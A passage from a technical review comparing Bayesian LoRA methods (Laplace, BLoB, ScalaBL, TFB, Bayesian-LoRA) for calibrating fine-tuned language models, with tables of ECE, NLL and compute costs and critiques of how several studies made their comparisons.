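The last-layer posterior covers only the vocabulary layer's two LoRA matrices, $A$ and $B$, which have about 289,000 weights between them, or 6% of the 4.5 million that fine-tuning adjusts. Leaving out LoRA's constant scaling factor, the logits are $W_0\phi + BA\phi$, and small changes to the two matrices alter them by

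$$\delta z \approx \delta B\,(A\phi) + B\,(\delta A\,\phi)$$

The first term depends on the features only through the eight numbers in $A\phi$. The second depends on all 4,096 features, but its size is proportional to $B$, which starts at zero and may still be small after a short fine-tuning run. This posterior can therefore respond less to unfamiliar features than a posterior over a full linear head.

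### Results with a prior from the training data

Yang and colleagues used six sets of questions with two to four possible answers. In their main test, they chose the prior by marginal likelihood and evaluated the model after 5,000 training steps. Each cell in the table gives the results for the point estimate, last-layer Laplace and all-layer Laplace, in that order.

| Task (training questions) | Accuracy, % | ECE | NLL |
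|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small (640) | 67.4 / 67.4 / 67.3 | 0.312 / 0.228 / 0.021 | 3.15 / 0.98 / 0.60 |
| ARC, challenge (1,119) | 66.3 / 66.2 / 65.3 | 0.310 / 0.182 / 0.074 | 3.28 / 1.21 / 0.88 |
| ARC, easy (2,251) | 84.7 / 84.7 / 85.1 | 0.134 / 0.116 / 0.054 | 1.26 / 0.87 / 0.49 |
| Winogrande, medium (2,558) | 73.4 / 73.4 / 73.4 | 0.230 / 0.226 / 0.074 | 1.51 / 1.45 / 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA (4,957) | 78.7 / 78.7 / 78.9 | 0.161 / 0.158 / 0.064 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.65 |
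| BoolQ (9,427) | 86.1 / 86.1 / 86.1 | 0.040 / 0.040 / 0.021 | 0.35 / 0.35 / 0.34 |

The all-layer posterior had by far the lowest ECE on most tasks, with almost no change in accuracy. The last-layer posterior helped on the three smallest training sets and hardly at all on the other three. This fits the earlier finding that the larger the training set, the less a last-layer posterior can lower confidence.

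Choosing the prior from the training data did not always work well. With Mistral-7B on the easy ARC questions, ECE rose from 0.085 for the point estimate to 0.191 with last-layer Laplace and 0.216 with all-layer Laplace. NLL improved from 0.75 to 0.48 with both methods, so the model had probably gone from overconfident to underconfident.

### Results with a prior from validation data

In a second test, Yang and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions to tune the prior precision. They fitted a temperature to the same questions, so the comparison is fair. The table averages their results over the six tasks. The two halves of the table also differ in training data and stopping point, so only comparisons within each half are exact.

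| Method | ECE, training-data prior | NLL | ECE, validation prior | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.198 | 1.76 | 0.180 | 1.42 |
| Temperature scaling | – | – | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.158 | 0.97 | 0.054 | 0.61 |
| All-layer Laplace | 0.051 | 0.60 | 0.048 | 0.57 |

The difference in ECE between the two posteriors fell from about 11 points to less than one. Each had the lower ECE on three of the six tasks, although the all-layer posterior had a slightly lower NLL on all six. Last-layer Laplace had almost the same NLL as temperature scaling, so most of its gain probably came from lowering confidence on all predictions.

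Yang and colleagues' measurements of the logits support this explanation. With the training-data prior, the last-layer posterior gave the logits much less variance than the all-layer posterior. Tuning on validation data increased that variance sharply. They note that the tuned posterior is very different from what Bayesian inference would produce, because the last layer has to supply variance that should come from earlier layers.

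The OpenBookQA models were also tested on science questions from ARC and on four MMLU subjects, which are further from the training data. With validation priors, average ECE over these six sets was 0.192 for the point estimate, 0.147 after temperature scaling, 0.129 for all-layer Laplace and 0.113 for last-layer Laplace. Last-layer Laplace also had the lowest ECE on every MMLU subject. These are the last layer's best results in the study, but they come from a single training task, and the ECE after temperature scaling varied by up to 0.06 between runs.

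### Which layers contribute the uncertainty

With the training-data prior, almost all the logit variance in the all-layer posterior came from layers below the vocabulary layer. This is partly due to the prior. In directions that no training question covers, layer $\ell$ adds $\lVert J_\ell\rVert^2/\lambda$ to the variance of a logit. If every layer has the same $\lambda$, layers with more weights or larger derivatives contribute more, whether or not their weights are more uncertain given the data.

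Yang and colleagues did not need to include every layer. When they applied the Laplace approximation to 8, 16 or 24 of the model's 32 layers, average ECE over the six tasks was 0.053, 0.043 and 0.043 respectively, compared with 0.051 when they applied it to all the LoRA weights.

In *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models*, Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested which layers matter most for calibration. They studied models in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. They applied the Laplace approximation to the second weight matrix of every expert, then repeated this with a different quarter of the layers excluded from the approximation each time. The table shows ECE on OpenBookQA.

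| Layers left out | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| First quarter | 0.135 | 0.152 |
| Second quarter | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| Third quarter | 0.079 | 0.087 |
| Last quarter | 0.066 | 0.071 |

Early layers appear to matter most in the ablation, but other figures in the paper raise doubts about the data. On all five tasks the two studies share, the point-estimate results for Qwen1.5-MoE are identical to Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B, including the standard deviations. On the small Winogrande set, the DeepSeek accuracies of all six methods are exactly 3.0 points above the Qwen accuracies, with the same standard deviations. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce these patterns, so the ablation deserves little weight until someone repeats it. The ablation also never treats the output layer as uncertain, so it cannot show how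 a last-layer posterior would compare.

### What the theorem about partly random networks covers

Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) answer the objection about expressiveness in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* by proving that a large enough network needs only $n$ random biases to approximate essentially any predictive distribution over $n$ outputs. This works because a random output can be written as a fixed function $f(x, \varepsilon)$ of the input and $n$ noise variables, and ordinary layers with fixed weights can approximate $f$.

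For example, suppose the logit for ironic praise should be 3 if irony is harmless and −3 if it reverses the praise, while the logit for plain praise should always be 3. A single random bias followed by enough fixed non-linear layers can approximate this, but a Gaussian over the weights of a final linear layer cannot, because it always makes the logit Gaussian. The theorem therefore supports making a few well-chosen parts of a network random, but it does not show that the weights of a final linear layer are a suitable choice.

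The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them from a few hundred texts or that the resulting distribution will match the Bayesian posterior. When classifying one text at a time, the main difficulty is learning the right class probabilities from limited data, since a flexible network can represent any class probabilities without random weights.

### Other ways to make LoRA weights uncertain

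Laplace-LoRA adds uncertainty after ordinary training. Variational methods learn it during training, and training-free methods add noise of a chosen size to a finished adapter. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compare several of these methods within one software framework:

- **BLoB** applies Bayes by Backprop to LoRA. Each weight in $A$ has its own mean and standard deviation, while $B$ has a single set of weights. With 4,096 inputs and rank 8, each adapted matrix needs 32,768 standard deviations.
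- **ScalaBL**, an earlier method by the same group, places a random vector $s$ between the two matrices, so the update is $B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A$. It needs only eight standard deviations per adapted matrix.
- **TFB** (training-free Bayesianization) uses one noise level for the whole model. It searches for the highest level that keeps the NLL on a reference dataset nearly unchanged.

All three need a full pass through the model for every sample. TFB also depends heavily on the reference data. Samplawski and colleagues used the training set. A fine-tuned model is often far too confident on its training data, so keeping its NLL there unchanged may leave much of the overconfidence in place.

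Bayesian-LoRA, by Lin and colleagues, is another variational method. It pairs each LoRA matrix with a small random matrix, 9 by 9 in the main tests, and expands the small matrix into the full LoRA matrix through learned projections. A normalising flow lets the small matrix have a non-Gaussian distribution. The method adds 0.42 million trainable parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million.

### Costs of Bayesian LoRA

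Lin and colleagues measured the costs on the medium Winogrande set, relative to ordinary LoRA:

| Method | Training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer Laplace | 1.05 | 1.9 |
| All-layer Laplace | 1.12 | 4.4 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | 1.11 | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 2 samples | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | 1.23 | 2.8 |

Peak memory was within about 5% of ordinary LoRA for all these methods. The 1.9 for last-layer Laplace is probably due to the software, since the method itself adds very little arithmetic. Bayesian-LoRA can predict as fast as ordinary LoRA if the user merges its average weights into the model, but it then predicts from a point estimate of the weights.

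Yang and colleagues found that fitting the all-layer posterior increased memory use during fine-tuning by only 1% to 5%. But Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace needed far more memory at prediction time than any other method, and that the difference grew quickly with model size. The linear approximation requires derivatives of the logits for every new text, which may explain much of the difference.

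### Are the gains from Bayesian-LoRA due to the posterior?

The 84% reduction in ECE that Lin and colleagues report comes from the small Winogrande set, where Bayesian-LoRA lowered ECE from 0.308 to 0.049 and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.128. On the challenging ARC questions, temperature scaling had the lower ECE, at 0.046 against 0.092 for Bayesian-LoRA. Across the six tasks, Bayesian-LoRA had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on four, but a lower ECE than last-layer Laplace on only two. Its NLL on the small Winogrande set was 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by always giving each of the two answers a 50% probability.

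The methods were probably not trained under the same conditions. Nearly all the figures for the point estimate, temperature scaling and Laplace match Yang and colleagues' published results to the last digit, so Lin and colleagues probably took them from there. They trained Bayesian-LoRA with label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the right answer slightly below 1 and so discourages extreme confidence even without a Bayesian method. Yang and colleagues do not list label smoothing among their settings. A fair test would also train ordinary LoRA with it.

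The comparison under distribution shift has a larger problem. The ECE values for last-layer Laplace match Yang and colleagues' results with a training-data prior, while those for all-layer Laplace match their results with a validation prior. This makes last-layer Laplace look much worse than it should. Its average ECE over the six shifted sets is 0.289 with the training-data prior but 0.113 with the validation prior, slightly lower than Bayesian-LoRA's 0.124.

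### A benchmark with a common training procedure

Samplawski and colleagues trained all their methods in the same framework, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They point out that current models can already answer many of the usual test questions. On the challenging ARC questions, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Such a test mostly measures how well a method corrects confidence on familiar material. Temperature scaling does this well, with an ECE of 0.028 on those questions, compared with 0.030 for BLoB. Laplace had an ECE of 0.429 with 87.9% accuracy, so its average confidence was about 45%.

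Winogrande leaves more to learn. The table shows ECE for Qwen3-4B with training sets of increasing size.

| Training questions | Point estimate | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL | TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.294 | 0.136 | 0.140 | 0.134 | 0.175 | 0.234 |
| 640 | 0.268 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.220 |
| 2,558 | 0.210 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.037 | 0.127 |
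| 10,234 | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.051 |

Here Laplace, BLoB and ScalaBL clearly beat temperature scaling with 2,558 training questions, though not with 160. But with the largest training set they used, Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling made both ECE and NLL slightly worse, even though they fitted the temperature on 30,164 validation questions. Chance is unlikely to explain a bad fit with that many questions. The validation questions, which came from Winogrande's largest training set, probably differed from the test questions. There were also between 3 and 190 validation questions for every training question, and in practice anyone with that many labels would train on most of them.

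Samplawski and colleagues recommend that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier collect a validation set and use temperature scaling. They find Bayesian methods most useful when the model knows little about the subject and has few training examples. Their software supports last-layer posteriors, but they did not test any, so the benchmark does not show how much it helps to treat the earlier layers as uncertain too.

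### Ordinary text classification

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate the importance of earlier layers. The vocabulary layer already has weights for the answer letters from pre-training, and fine-tuning changes it only slightly. The letters also have no fixed meaning, since "B" can be the right answer to one question about glaciers and the wrong answer to the next. The choice of letter therefore depends mostly on the backbone. A classifier for support tickets has a new head with fixed classes, trained entirely on the labelled texts, so more of its uncertainty could be in the last layer.

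Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary text classification, using two RoBERTa encoders. The table averages their results over five tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two sentences are paraphrases, whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts, and whether a sentence is grammatical, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The averages exclude a sixth, very small dataset on which the smaller encoder did no better than chance. Each method used the same held-out 20% of the training data for tuning.

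| Method | RoBERTa-base: ECE | NLL | RoBERTa-large: ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 0.141 | 0.69 | 0.128 | 0.70 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.037 | 0.47 | 0.033 | 0.41 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.080 | 0.52 | 0.057 | 0.43 |
| All-layer Laplace | 0.030 | 0.47 | 0.029 | 0.40 |

Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than last-layer Laplace in nine of the ten comparisons. All-layer Laplace had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in eight, but mostly by less than the variation between runs. Last-layer Laplace trailed the other two methods most on the word-meaning task, where its ECE with RoBERTa-large was 0.131, compared with 0.064 for temperature scaling and 0.047 for all-layer Laplace.

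RoBERTa's standard head has a hidden layer before the final one, so the last-layer posterior probably omits some of the head's newly learned weights. A posterior over both head layers, with the encoder fixed, would show how much of the difference comes from the encoder, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.
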